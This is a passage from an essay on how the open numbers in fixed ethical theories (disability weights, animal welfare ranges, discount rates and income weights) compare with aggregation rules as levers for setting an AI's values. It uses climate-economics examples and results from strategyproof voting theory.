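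*How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries* (Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) reports this and then repeats the exercise with 37,318 people in Japan. Of the 226 weights comparable with the global set, 55 differed by more than a factor of two. Some of that may be cultural, but some looks like noise, since the Japanese respondents rated a moderate acute infection (0.424) as worse than a severe one (0.242). A smaller survey, *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, has a similar reversal, with severe intellectual disability at 0.040 and borderline intellectual disability at 0.304.

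The researchers have also removed parameters. Turner and colleagues note that earlier rounds of the study gave less weight to healthy years lost by the young and the old, and discounted future years. The study's estimates of disease burden have done neither since the 2010 round.

### Weights across species

Many utilitarians give moral standing to animals and so have to decide how much a hen's misery counts compared with a person's. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* proposes numbers for 11 farmed species. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states an animal can experience, expressed here as a share of the human range.

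Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, assumed that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally in any species. Nobody can directly measure the intensity of a hen's pain, so the researchers searched the literature for more than 90 traits that might accompany intense experience, such as the ability to drop a habit that no longer brings a reward. They built several models that turn the traits into scores and combined the results by simulation. They then adjusted for the probability that each species is sentient and for how fast it seems to perceive the world.

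| Species (human = 1) | Median | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 | 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 | 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 | 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 | 0.073 |

These ranges are very wide. Suppose a campaign moves hens out of cages and spares each one a quarter of the worst suffering she can feel. If, within each species, the greatest pleasure is as good as the worst suffering is bad, then at the median weight, sparing 12 hens for a year does as much good as giving one person an extra year of healthy life. At the 95th percentile it takes about 5 hens, and at the 5th percentile it takes 2,000.

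Part of the width comes from the choice of models. The bottom figure for pigs would rise to 0.20 without the model based on the number of neurons. The researchers left out other models, including one that critics could have called biased in favour of animals. They find it implausible that bees have a larger range than salmon, but they saw no principled way to correct this. They call the estimates "placeholders", but also the best available.

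### New lives, and who counts

Utilitarians also disagree about whether adding a happy person makes the world better. One way to express the disagreement is as a choice of critical level, L, the lifetime welfare a new life must exceed to make the world better. The value of a population is then the total after subtracting L from each person's lifetime welfare.

One population has 10 billion people, each with a lifetime welfare of 80, and another has a trillion people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living. If L, the amount subtracted from each person's welfare before adding, is 0, the larger population ranks higher, by 1,000 billion units to 800 billion. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. At L = 0.5 the smaller population ranks higher, by 795 billion to 500 billion. The ranking switches at an L of about 0.2. But a positive L also counts some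 lives worth living as losses. At L = 0.5, for example, adding a person with a welfare of 0.3 lowers the total.

The formula also leaves open whose welfare it covers. Baum mentions future generations and the AI itself as candidates, and argues that such choices can matter more than whether to use social choice.

Standing also comes in degrees. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth weighted each creature's pleasure by its capacity for pleasure. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) argues that comparisons between species made such weights seem objective and so helped him justify unequal weights for different groups of humans by the same "order of evolution". John Stuart Mill had wanted everyone to count equally. A designer today can give all humans the same weight, but the formula would work equally well with Edgeworth's unequal weights.

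### An ecocentric formula

An ecocentric theory has no use for disability weights, but needs others in their place. No ecocentric formula is as well established as the economists' one. A simple version might be

V = the sum, over all years, of (Σ a × H + Σ b × S) ÷ (1 + δ)^t

Here H is the health of an ecosystem on a scale from 0 to 1, and S is 1 if a species survives and 0 if it does not. Each ecosystem has its own weight a, and each species has its own weight b.

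If designers gave each species the same b, insects would dominate the total, because they make up about half of all named species. Designers could instead favour species with few close relatives, or species that many others depend on. They would have to decide whether the parasite that causes Guinea worm disease deserves any weight. They would also have to draw the borders between ecosystems. If they split one forest into two without halving its a, the forest would count double.

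Ecosystem health itself combines several measures, such as productivity and species diversity. Fertiliser often makes a grassland more productive while reducing the number of plant species in it. Suppose productivity rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and diversity falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If the health score is a weighted average of the two, the fertiliser has improved the grassland when productivity has more than 40% of the weight and harmed it when productivity has less.

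Analysts can avoid choosing such weights by leaving nature out of their models, but this in effect sets every a and b to zero. Zito Guerriero and colleagues list biodiversity loss among the damages that climate models often omit.

### Parameters, constants and structure

The argument for a fixed theory is based on a count of only the explicit parameters, the handful that appear as symbols in the formula. Designers also need measurement constants, which convert observations into the quantities the formula adds up. They also make non-numerical structural choices, which determine what the numbers apply to.

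| | Utilitarian theory | Ecocentric theory |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit parameters | δ, η and the critical level L | δ, and the weight of productivity against diversity |
| Measurement constants | 235 disability weights; a welfare range for each species | A weight for each species and each ecosystem |
| Structural choices | What welfare is; whose welfare counts; whether to average before applying η | Where one ecosystem ends; whether parasites count; what condition counts as healthy |

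A structural choice can cancel the effect of a parameter. A government could publish η = 2, which implies strong concern for the poor, but then apply the formula to average incomes, so that inequality within each generation doesn't affect the result.

### Manipulating the inputs

Even after designers have settled all of this, people can change what a fixed theory recommends by changing the beings whose welfare it counts. Baum noted that one way is to alter their capacity for experience. Suppose a system that maximises experienced welfare has banned cages for hens. An egg company could breed hens that feel half as much, so each cage would do half the harm, and the system might lift the ban. This isn't obviously an abuse, since the hens really would suffer less. Increasing the capacity for experience is more worrying, because someone who built creatures or software with 100 times the human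 welfare range could draw resources away from everybody else.

Someone could also manipulate the outcome by creating large numbers of beings. Baum discusses mass-produced AI systems only as voters, but the tactic would also work under any fixed theory that counts their welfare. Suppose that during a power shortage a system can supply either a town of 10,000 people or a data centre full of sentient AIs, and everyone who goes without loses one unit of welfare. With 10,001 AIs, the data centre gets the power. If each AI would lose only a tenth of a unit, the owner needs just over 100,000 copies, whereas 10,001 would still be enough in an election. Weighting welfare by intensity therefore makes the manipulation more expensive, though perhaps not by much if copying software is cheap.

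A positive critical level doesn't help here. It can imply that creating the copies is a mistake, but once they exist, their losses count like anyone else's. Designers could deny AIs moral standing altogether, but if the AIs are sentient, a theory meant to cover all sentient beings would then exclude some of them.

Influencing the evidence would usually be easier. Rethink Priorities lowers an animal's score when data are missing, and suspects that carp and salmon score below pigs and chickens largely because they have attracted less research. A fish-farming industry that wanted to keep the weights low could discourage research on fish without falsifying anything.

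### Are the constants matters of fact?

A defender of fixed theories can reply that nobody gets to choose most of these numbers, because they are empirical. This is true of some, such as the number of blind people, and partly true even of δ. If humanity died out, later damage would harm nobody, so a small discount for that risk is not biased against future people. Zito Guerriero and colleagues report that the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change used 0.1% a year, which corresponds to a 9.5% risk of extinction within a century. A risk of one in six would give about 0.18%. An official who set δ at 2.5% on these grounds would have to believe that the risk of extinction within a century was above 90%.

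If only experience matters, species weights are also empirical in principle, because how much a hen can suffer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the evidence is consistent with a weight for hens anywhere from 0.002 to 0.869, so whoever picks the figure has nearly as much freedom as if it were a matter of taste.

The reply is weakest for the health weights. The weight for blindness went from 0.600 to 0.195 and then to 0.338, though blindness itself did not change. The surveys establish how people answer a question, and Abdi, Bashir and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, object that policymakers receive a contested value judgment as if it were an epidemiological fact. A utilitarian system that relies on these weights is using an aggregate of people's judgments, so rewriting the survey questions can change its recommendations. This is one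 of the manipulations that a fixed theory was supposed to prevent. Abdi and colleagues want disability advocates and people in poorer countries to help revise the weights, which might well improve them but would also add more aggregation.

The defender can also point out that aggregation requires many of the same choices. If the public wants an AI to care about hens, for example, the AI's designers still need to know how much hens can suffer. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025), by Kevin Baum (not the Seth Baum of the earlier examples) and Marija Slavkovik, argues that a designer who replaces moral theory with people's preferences only moves the moral choices, often to where they are harder to see.

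Voters can do without some of the constants, however. Someone who votes to fund an eye clinic instead of a back-pain clinic compares the two directly and needs no disability weight for either. But an AI that makes thousands of decisions a day can't put each one to a vote, so its designers would still need something like the table of weights.

The defender therefore has a good answer, at least for AI, to the charge that a fixed theory needs more numbers than aggregation does. But the premise that only a few numbers remain open is false. Designers could make fewer decisions by adopting the whole Global Burden of Disease table, but they would then have to choose between following every revision, which lets the study's researchers change the system's values, and keeping one version with its mistakes.

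Still, only a few of the numbers affect nearly every decision. A new weight for infertility changes little outside reproductive medicine, whereas a new δ changes the value of anything with consequences decades away.

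## How far a few numbers can change a decision

Critics of fixed theories say that whoever sets the numbers a theory leaves open has about as much power as someone who controls an aggregation rule. Climate economics is a good test of this claim because climate economists have used one formula for decades with very different values of δ and η.

### The Ramsey formula

The parameter δ marks down future welfare, but governments usually need a rate for marking down future money. Economists get one from an equation that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

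discount rate = δ + η × g

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The second term accounts for people in a growing economy being richer later, when an extra dollar will be worth less to them. In the formula, an extra dollar is worth 1 ÷ c^η to someone who consumes c. If consumption grows by 2% a year, the value of that dollar falls by about 2% a year at η = 1 and about 4% a year at η = 2. Adding δ gives the full discount rate.

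Growth is a forecast, not an ethical parameter, but it matters as much as the other two. With δ = 0.1% and η = 1, an economy that shrinks by 1% a year has a discount rate of −0.9%. Future people would then be poorer than us, and $1 million of damage in 100 years would count as about $2.5 million today.

### Stern and Nordhaus

Stern's 2006 review for the British government concluded that unchecked climate change would cost the world at least 5% of its output every year, while avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1%. It called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. Stern used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and growth of about 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%.

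The economist William Nordhaus, who had spent decades building climate-economy models, replied in 2007 that this conclusion depended on the near-zero δ and the particular utility function. He argued that it would not hold with values that matched market interest rates. His own model used δ = 1.5% and η = 2, which give a discount rate of 5.5% when growth is 2%.

The table shows what $1 million of damage is worth today at these rates and three others.

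| Discount rate | Damage in 10 years | Damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (Stern) | $870,000 | $249,000 |
| 2% | $820,000 | $138,000 |
| 3% | $744,000 | $52,000 |
| 5.5% (Nordhaus) | $585,000 | $4,700 |
| 7% | $508,000 | $1,150 |

The present value of damage ten years away is about one and a half times as large at Stern's discount rate as at Nordhaus's. For damage a century away, it is more than 50 times as large. A flood barrier that costs $100,000 and prevents $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth building only if the discount rate is below about 2.3%, so raising the rate from 2% to 3% reverses the decision.

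δ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, although people often describe the dispute as one about δ. Doubling η at Stern's growth rate adds 1.3 points, and Nordhaus's faster growth then adds the other 1.4. If growth changes first, it accounts for 0.7 points and η for 2.0. So roughly a sixth to a third of the gap is a disagreement about the future economy, which evidence could in principle settle.

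Nordhaus argues for market rates because money spent on the climate could earn a return elsewhere. At 5.5%, $4,700 invested today grows to $1 million in 100 years, which could pay for $1 million of climate damage at that time. Spending $249,000 today to prevent that damage therefore looks wasteful. But somebody has to make the investment, leave it alone for a century and give the money to the right people, and Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) point out that winners rarely compensate losers in practice. Zito Guerriero and colleagues also report that estimates of the social cost of carbon based on market rates have risen when interest rates fell, so changes in the bond market can affect how urgent climate policy appears.

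Stern and his supporters argue that a δ much above zero discriminates against people because of when they were born. Ramsey called such discounting "ethically indefensible". The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that a δ of zero would require too much of people now alive, since a tiny benefit to each of an unlimited number of future generations could justify almost any sacrifice today.

Partha Dasgupta, another economist, accepted Stern's δ but attacked the η of 1. In a simple economy with no technological progress, the saving rate that maximises total welfare is

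(return on savings − δ) ÷ (η × return on savings)

With a 4% return, Stern's values imply that people should save 97.5% of their income, which Dasgupta called absurd. Raising η to 2 lowers the figure to 49%. The 97.5% figure is so high partly because the model of the economy is simple. In a model closer to the ones Stern and Nordhaus used, Stern's values imply saving 25–32%. Stern later conceded that there was a case for a higher η, but noted that it would also imply much more redistribution from rich to poor today.

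Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, did not take a side. He was sceptical of Stern's very low discount rate, but also thought economists were much less sure of the right rate than they seemed.

### What the rate does to the cost of carbon

Economists consider a carbon policy worth adopting if avoiding a tonne of emissions costs less than the damage the tonne would do. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, estimated that damage with a model called GIVE. The model projects population, economic growth and emissions up to the year 2300, calculates the resulting warming and sea-level rise, and estimates the monetary value of the effects on farming, mortality, energy use and coasts. To find the effect of one extra tonne, they added a pulse of emissions in 2020 and totalled the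 additional damage. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times with different assumptions about the uncertain facts.

| Discount rate | Average social cost per tonne | Range covering 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $80 | $12–$197 |
| 2.5% | $118 | $23–$280 |
| 2% | $185 | $44–$413 |
| 1.5% | $308 | $94–$626 |

All four averages come from this one model. (Zito Guerriero and colleagues mistakenly describe the top and bottom ones as averages across studies.) Halving the rate from 3% to 1.5% nearly quadruples the social cost.

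Whether that changes a decision depends on what the policy costs per tonne of emissions avoided. At $100 a tonne, a policy passes at a discount rate of 2.5% and fails at 3%. At $50 it passes at all four rates, and at $400 it fails at all four, so disputes over which of the four to use don't affect the decision in those cases.

Rennert and colleagues also broke down the difference between their $185 and the $44 that an older version of Nordhaus's model gives. Updating the climate model and the projections raised the figure to $59, and new damage estimates raised it to $80. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% added the remaining $105, or 74% of the increase. But they changed the rate last, so it multiplied a figure that the earlier changes had already raised. If each change multiplies the cost by the same factor in any order, lowering the rate first would have added only about $58, or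 41% of the increase. Lowering the rate also involved changing both parameters, with δ falling from 0.8% to 0.2% and η from 1.57 to 1.24.

*The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* varies the discount rate, the damage estimates and the path of warming separately. With warming of 2 °C, the social cost is $1,200 per tonne at a low discount rate, $510 at a medium one and $93 at a high one, a thirteenfold range. Using Nordhaus's damage estimates instead divides each figure by slightly more than three. Going from 1.5 °C to 3 °C of warming roughly doubles the cost at the low rate, from $910 to $1,800, but raises it only from $84 to $110 at the high rate. An official who sets a high discount rate therefore also reduces how much the scientific evidence about warming affects the result.

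Discount rates have less influence than this across the published literature. Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite an analysis in which discount rates explain 25% of the variance between estimates, so most of the variation comes from other choices and from disagreement about facts. In a regression in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, raising δ by one percentage point lowers the estimate by $112 per tonne of carbon (about $31 per tonne of carbon dioxide). Raising η lowers it by $45 (about $12).

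### Weighting by income

If a dollar matters less to our wealthier descendants than to us, it also matters less to an American than to a much poorer Bangladeshi. Most studies use η only to compare generations, so in the regression it looks like a second discount rate.

Guidance that the US government issued in 2023, and later withdrew, allowed agencies to apply this reasoning by giving each group's costs and benefits a weight:

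weight = (median US income ÷ the group's income)^η

The guidance suggested η = 1.4, which makes a dollar count 2.6 times as much for someone with half the median income and nearly 5 times as much for someone with a third of it.

Prest and colleagues used country incomes in the GIVE model and found that these weights raise the social cost of carbon nearly eightfold at η = 1.4. Most climate damage falls outside the United States, and the median American is richer than over 90% of the world's population, so nearly all of the damage gets a weight above one.

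The weighted social cost of carbon is $400 per tonne when δ is 1.5%, and rises to over $1,300 as δ falls to 0.1%. The unweighted cost is $66 in the 2023 version of Nordhaus's model if current policies continue, according to *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*.

Prest and colleagues used the same δ and the same η for their weighted and unweighted figures, so the eightfold increase comes only from also applying η between countries. An agency could publish δ = 0.1% and η = 1.4 and still report either about $170 or more than $1,300. That choice changes the result more than moving δ from one end of its usual range to the other.

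Once an agency uses the weights, their effect depends heavily on η. They multiply the social cost by about 4 at η = 1, by about 10 at η = 1.5 and by more than 25 at η = 2. These figures probably understate the effect, because Prest and colleagues did not weight for income differences within countries. Standing makes a comparable difference. Excluding damage to foreigners can change the result by a factor of ten, and so can the choice between counting their dollars equally and weighting them by income.

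As η rises, the weights have a larger effect, but the social cost first falls and then rises. Prest and colleagues explain this U-shape by η's three roles. It sets the attitude to risk. It also discounts damage to richer future people, which lowers the social cost, and gives more weight to damage in countries poorer than the United States, which raises it.

In a simplified case, the last two effects alone produce the U. Two people each face $1 million of damage in 100 years. One has a typical American income today and the other has a tenth of that. Both incomes grow by 2% a year, so each will be 7.2 times as high by then, and δ is zero. The American will be much richer than a typical American today, so a higher η reduces the weight on the American's damage. The poorer person will have 72% of today's typical American income, so a higher η increases the weight on that person's damage.

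| η | Damage to the American | Damage to the poorer person | Total | Total without income weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00m | $1.00m | $2.00m | $2.00m |
| 0.5 | $0.37m | $1.17m | $1.55m | $0.74m |
| 1 | $0.14m | $1.38m | $1.52m | $0.28m |
| 1.4 | $0.06m | $1.57m | $1.63m | $0.13m |
| 2 | $0.02m | $1.91m | $1.92m | $0.04m |

If typical Americans can prevent all of this damage for $1.6 million today, the project passes at η = 0, fails at 0.5 and 1, and passes again at 1.4 and 2. Supporters of the project would therefore prefer an η at either end of the scale to one in the middle.

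The result also depends on who pays. If the $1.6 million came from people with a tenth of the American income, then at η = 1.4 it would count as about $40 million and the project would clearly fail. Prest and colleagues stress that analysts have to weight costs in the same way as benefits. If they do, using a German reference income instead of an American one doesn't change the decision, because it rescales both sides equally. An analyst who compared a weighted benefit with an unweighted cost could make almost any climate policy look worthwhile.

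Income weights also make it harder to take the ethical parameters from the market. An interest rate can at most reveal the sum δ + η × g. With 2% growth, Nordhaus's δ of 1.5% and η of 2 give 5.5%, but so do a δ of 0.1% and an η of 2.7. Without income weights, the choice of pair makes no difference. With them, a dollar of damage to someone with a third of the American income counts 9 times as much as a dollar of damage to an American under the first pair, and 19 times as much under the second.

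### From adding up to the worst off

A designer can even switch from one ethical theory to another by changing a single number, η. The two ends of its scale are simple addition and concern only for the worst off (the maximin principle), which philosophers usually treat as rival theories of justice.

Take three policies that would leave a poor person and a rich person with these incomes:

| Policy | Poor person | Rich person | Best when η is |
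|---|---|---|---|
| P | $10,000 | $100,000 | below about 0.8 |
| Q | $20,000 | $60,000 | between about 0.8 and 2.9 |
| R | $25,000 | $30,000 | above about 2.9 |

Policy P produces the largest total income, and R does the most for the poor person. Each policy is best for some value of η, so an official who could choose η freely could choose the policy. But Prest and colleagues give 1 to 2 as the typical range for η, and Q is best throughout that range. An official who had to stay within it could not change which policy wins.

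### How many rankings the numbers can reach

As η rises, the complete ranking of the three policies changes from PQR to QPR, then to QRP, then to RQP. No value of η produces the other two possible rankings, PRQ and RPQ, because Q never comes last.

Mathematicians have worked out a general limit of this kind for linear scores, where each option's score is a fixed amount plus a fixed multiple of each parameter. The two projects from the beginning have linear scores if the parameter is w, the weight on welfare in 50 years. Project A always scores 100, and project B scores 300w. Their ranking changes only at w = 1/3, where they tie, which corresponds to a δ of about 2.2%.

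With five options and one parameter, each option's score is a straight line when plotted against the parameter. Two straight lines cross at most once, so each pair of options can change places at most once. Five options make ten pairs, so the ranking can change at most ten times as the parameter moves from its lowest value to its highest, which allows at most 11 rankings. There are 120 ways to rank five options, so at least 109 are out of reach. For m options the maximum is 1 + m(m − 1)/2. *Ranking Patterns of the Unfolding Model and Arrangements* (Kamiya, Orlik and colleagues, 2004) gives the same number for a model in which people rank options by how close the options are to them on a line.

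Two parameters define a plane, and each pair of options ties along a line in it. Five options make ten pairs, and ten lines can divide a plane into at most 56 regions. But wherever A ties with B and B ties with C, A must also tie with C, so the three lines for any trio of options meet at a single point. Each of the ten trios therefore reduces the number of regions by one, leaving 46, each with its own ranking.

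The same reasoning works for any number of parameters. The maximum is a sum of Stirling numbers, which for five options are the coefficients in

t(t + 1)(t + 2)(t + 3)(t + 4) = t⁵ + 10t⁴ + 35t³ + 50t² + 24t

One parameter can produce at most 1 + 10 = 11 rankings, two at most 1 + 10 + 35 = 46, three at most 96, and four all 120. Kamiya, Takemura and Tokushige (2010), in *Application of arrangement theory to unfolding models*, state the general formula and credit it partly to Good and Tideman's *Stirling numbers and a geometric structure from voting theory* (1977). Their version concerns options ranked by distance, but Kamiya and Takemura (2002), in *Characterization of Rankings Generated by Linear Discriminant Analysis*, show that ranking by distance is equivalent to ranking by a linear score, and the same maximum holds for linear scores in general.

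| Options | All possible rankings | 1 parameter | 2 parameters | 3 parameters | 4 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 120 | 11 | 46 | 96 | 120 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 46 | 916 | 10,366 | 73,639 |

To reach every ranking, a designer needs one parameter fewer than there are options. If the scores were linear in δ and η, somebody who controls both could reach at most 916 of the more than 3.6 million possible rankings of ten options.

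In practice the scores often aren't linear, so two options can swap places more than once. The climate project that passed, failed and passed again as η rose swapped places twice with doing nothing. With repeated swaps, varying one parameter might produce more than 11 rankings of five options. But the maximum assumes that the parameter can take any value, and an official who has to keep δ between 0.1% and 1.5% can usually produce far fewer.

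The fixed amounts in each option's score, not the parameters, determine which 11 rankings are available. These amounts come from measurement constants such as disability weights. When people rank five options by distance along a line, the results of Kamiya and colleagues imply that moving the options can produce 720 different sets of 11 rankings. Someone who can revise both the constants and the parameter can therefore obtain any of the 120 rankings.

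### Compared with an aggregation rule

An aggregation rule such as the Borda count can produce any of the 120 rankings of five options, given the right ballots. But the voters supply the ballots, so a designer who controls only the rule can't choose freely among all 120.

In the earlier example, 60 of 100 annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40 rank them Y, Z, X. Suppose a first choice earns 1 point, a second choice s points and a last choice none. X then has 60 points and Y has 40 + 60s, so Y wins if s is above 1/3. Here too the contest is over one number, and changing s can produce only two of the six possible rankings. With five options, the designer sets three such numbers, for second, third and fourth place. The scores are linear in all three, so for any given set of ballots the designer can reach at most 96 of the 120 rankings.

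Control over δ and η is therefore weaker than control over the points in a five-option election, but the difference is smaller than comparing 11 or 46 with 120 suggests. A designer who could invent any rule could pick any ranking.

A single parameter also ties separate decisions together. Suppose a government uses one discount rate for ten projects whose benefits come later than their costs. Each project passes if the official rate is below that project's break-even rate, so changing the official rate can produce only 11 different sets of approvals, whereas ten separate votes could produce 1,024. The flood barrier breaks even at 2.3% and a carbon rule at 3%, so any rate low enough to approve the barrier also approves the carbon rule. A lobby that wants the barrier but wants to block the carbon rule would have to persuade the government to use different rates for different projects.

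Many decisions, though, are a choice between approving one project and rejecting it. Two options can be ranked in only two ways, and changing one number can produce either ranking. An official can get the flood barrier approved by setting the rate just below 2.3%, or rejected by setting it just above. If other people would accept either rate, whoever sets it has as much power over that decision as someone casting the only vote.

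## Whether voting on a number is harder to manipulate

The idea that contests over a few parameters are easier to govern has its best formal support when a government puts a single number, such as the discount rate, to a vote instead of leaving it to one official. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order, but preferences over a single number are often single-peaked. Someone who wants 3% will usually prefer 4% to 5%, and 2% to 1%. Taking the median of the votes is strategyproof when preferences have this shape.

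### The median voter

Suppose five parties in a parliament want discount rates of 0%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 7%. If the government uses the mean of their reports and everyone is honest, the rate is 2.6%. The party that wants 3% can get it by reporting 5%.

The other parties can exaggerate too. If reports can range from 0% to 10%, the three parties that want the lowest rates will report 0%, the one that wants the highest will report 10%, and the party that wants 3% can still bring the mean to 3% by reporting 5%. Nobody can then gain by changing their report. If the ceiling is 20% instead, the party that wants the highest rate reports 20%, the other four report 0%, and the mean is 4%. Whoever sets the ceiling can therefore change the discount rate, in this case by one percentage point.

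The median of the five honest reports is 2%. If the party that wants 3% reports 5%, the median stays at 2%. That party can move the median only by reporting less than 2%, which moves it further from 3%. The same holds for every party above the median, and in reverse for every party below it.

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the median also wins a majority vote against any other option. In the example, the parties that want 0%, 1% and 2% would vote for 2% over any higher rate, and those that want 2%, 3% and 7% would vote for it over any lower rate. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) sets out this result and later ones that build on it.

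The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to the median rule here because single-peaked preferences exclude most rankings. Of the 120 ways to rank five rates, only 16 are single-peaked. The rule also asks voters only for their favourite, so they cannot rank a rival lower to hurt its chances. In the earlier five-voter election, everyone's preferences were single-peaked, with B between A and C, yet one voter could change the Borda result by lying. The median rule would have elected A, the majority's choice, without anyone having to lie.

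### Moulin's fixed ballots

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified all the strategyproof rules that treat voters alike and never choose an option when everyone would prefer another. With n voters, every such rule takes the median of their n favourites and n − 1 ballots that the designer fills in beforehand. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, call these added ballots "phantom voters".

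According to the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), when voters have single-peaked preferences, a rule that is strategyproof for individuals also resists manipulation by groups. Two parties that want a higher rate therefore gain nothing by coordinating to misreport their preferences.

But the designer's choice of fixed ballots can decide the result. With five parties there are four of them:

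| Where the designer puts the four fixed ballots | Resulting rate |
|---|---|
| All four at the bottom of the scale | 0% |
| Three at the bottom, one at the top | 1% |
| Two at the bottom, two at the top | 2% |
| One at the bottom, three at the top | 3% |
| All four at the top | 7% |
| All four at 1.4% | 1.4% |

The third row is the ordinary median. The second has the same effect as giving 0% two extra votes, which a designer could defend as votes for future generations. In the last row, the rate stays at 1.4% unless all five parties want a higher rate or all five want a lower one. All six rules are strategyproof and treat the parties alike. If the designer may choose rates that every party dislikes, then under Moulin's result they can add n + 1 fixed ballots for n parties. Six ballots at 5.5% would impose that rate even if all five parties wanted 0%.

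Rules that give some voters more weight can be strategyproof too. Border and Jordan mention a consortium of oil companies that adopted one in 1954 to set Iran's annual oil output. Each company voted for an output level, and its vote was weighted by its fixed share in the consortium. The consortium chose the highest level for which companies holding at least 70% of the shares had voted for that much or more. No company could gain by exaggerating, but companies with just over 30% of the shares could hold output down for everyone.

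### One rate or many valuations

Voting on a rate also keeps decisions consistent over time. If the five parties instead valued each project at their own rates and averaged the results, they could later reverse a decision. Suppose they must choose between $100 in 50 years and $120 in 60 years. Today they value the $120 at $49 on average and the $100 at $45, so they plan to wait for the larger sum. In 50 years, with the same rates, they would take the $100, because they would value $120 due ten years later at only $95 on average.

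*On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) reports that this happens generically when a rule respects both unanimous opinions and diverse rates. Research on the alternative, a single rate that all members endorse, has found that it amounts to following one member. The median also follows one party's favourite rate, unless it falls on one of the designer's fixed ballots. But which party's rate prevails depends on what all five want, so that party isn't a dictator.

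A vote on the rate has less of an advantage over separate yes-or-no votes on projects. If each party judges projects only by its preferred discount rate, the two methods approve the same ones. The flood barrier that breaks even at 2.3% gets the votes of the parties that want 0%, 1% and 2%, and it also passes at the median rate of 2%. Both methods are strategyproof in this case. Voting on the rate saves time and holds every party to the same rate for all projects.

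### Two numbers at once

The discount rate is δ + η × growth. Suppose growth is 2% and three parties, Red, Blue and Green, vote separately on the two parameters, δ and η.

| | δ | η | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wants | 0% | 2 | 4% |
| Blue wants | 4% | 0 | 4% |
| Green wants | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Median of each number | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Two of the three parties want a discount rate of 4%, but the medians give 0%. If Red cares about the rate, it can pretend to want a δ of 4%, which raises both the median δ and the discount rate to 4%. Blue could get the same rate by pretending to want an η of 2. If both lie, the median δ is 4%, the median η is 2, and the rate is 8%.

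The median fails here because Red's best δ depends on η. Red wants a δ of zero when η is 2, but 4% when η is 0. Preferences are separable if a voter's ranking of values for one number never depends on the other numbers. Border and Jordan (1983) proved that separability is what makes voting on several numbers strategyproof. With separable preferences, any strategyproof rule that respects unanimity splits into one strategyproof rule for each number. If the rule must also handle preferences in which the numbers interact even slightly, the only strategyproof rule that respects unanimity is dictatorship.

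The proof relies on one voter's choice of one number affecting another voter's choice of a second. Suppose an environment ministry chooses η, and the treasury then sets δ to bring the discount rate to 4%. The ministry would like an η of 1 and a δ of 0%. If it honestly asks for an η of 1, the treasury sets δ at 2%. If it asks for 1.8, δ falls to 0.4%, much closer to the 0% it wants. The ministry therefore has a reason to overstate its preferred η, even though it has complete control over that number.

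*Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods* (Zhou, 1991) reaches a similar result for a broader class of preferences. If voters may have any continuous and convex preferences (convex means roughly that voters like compromises), every strategyproof rule for a decision with more than one dimension is dictatorial.

Separable preferences do not guarantee a good result either. Suppose the treasury wants a δ of 2% and an η of 1, while the ministry wants a δ of 0% and an η of 2. If the treasury sets δ and the ministry sets η, they get a δ of 2% and an η of 2, which gives a discount rate of 6%, although both wanted 4%. The midpoint, a δ of 1% and an η of 1.5, would have given 4%. Border and Jordan use a division of control like this one to show that strategyproof rules for several numbers can be inefficient.

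Some people probably do have separable preferences over δ and η. A philosopher who thinks it wrong to discount people for being born later will want a δ near zero whatever η is. A coal company or a solar manufacturer cares about the policy the formula produces, so its best δ depends on η. Separate votes on δ and η are therefore easier for interest groups to manipulate than for people who vote on principle, and interest groups are also the most likely to try.

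### Choosing the ballot and the agenda

Even if all three parties vote honestly, the result depends on which numbers they vote on. When growth is known, any two of δ, η and the discount rate determine the third, so a designer can put any two on the ballot.

| Numbers on the ballot | Medians | Resulting δ and η | Whose favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ and η | 0% and 0 | 0% and 0 | Green's |
| δ and the discount rate | 0% and 4% | 0% and 2 | Red's |
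| η and the discount rate | 0 and 4% | 4% and 0 | Blue's |

Each of the three ballots makes a different party the winner, even though they seem to be different ways of asking the same question. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, notes more generally that the outcome of voting one dimension at a time changes if someone defines the dimensions differently.

Parliament could vote on whole packages instead. Suppose each party prefers packages closer to its favourite and measures distance in percentage points of the discount rate. With 2% growth, a difference of 1 in η then counts as 2 points.

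| Package | Discount rate | Distance from Red's favourite | From Blue's | From Green's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 2%, η = 1 | 4% | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
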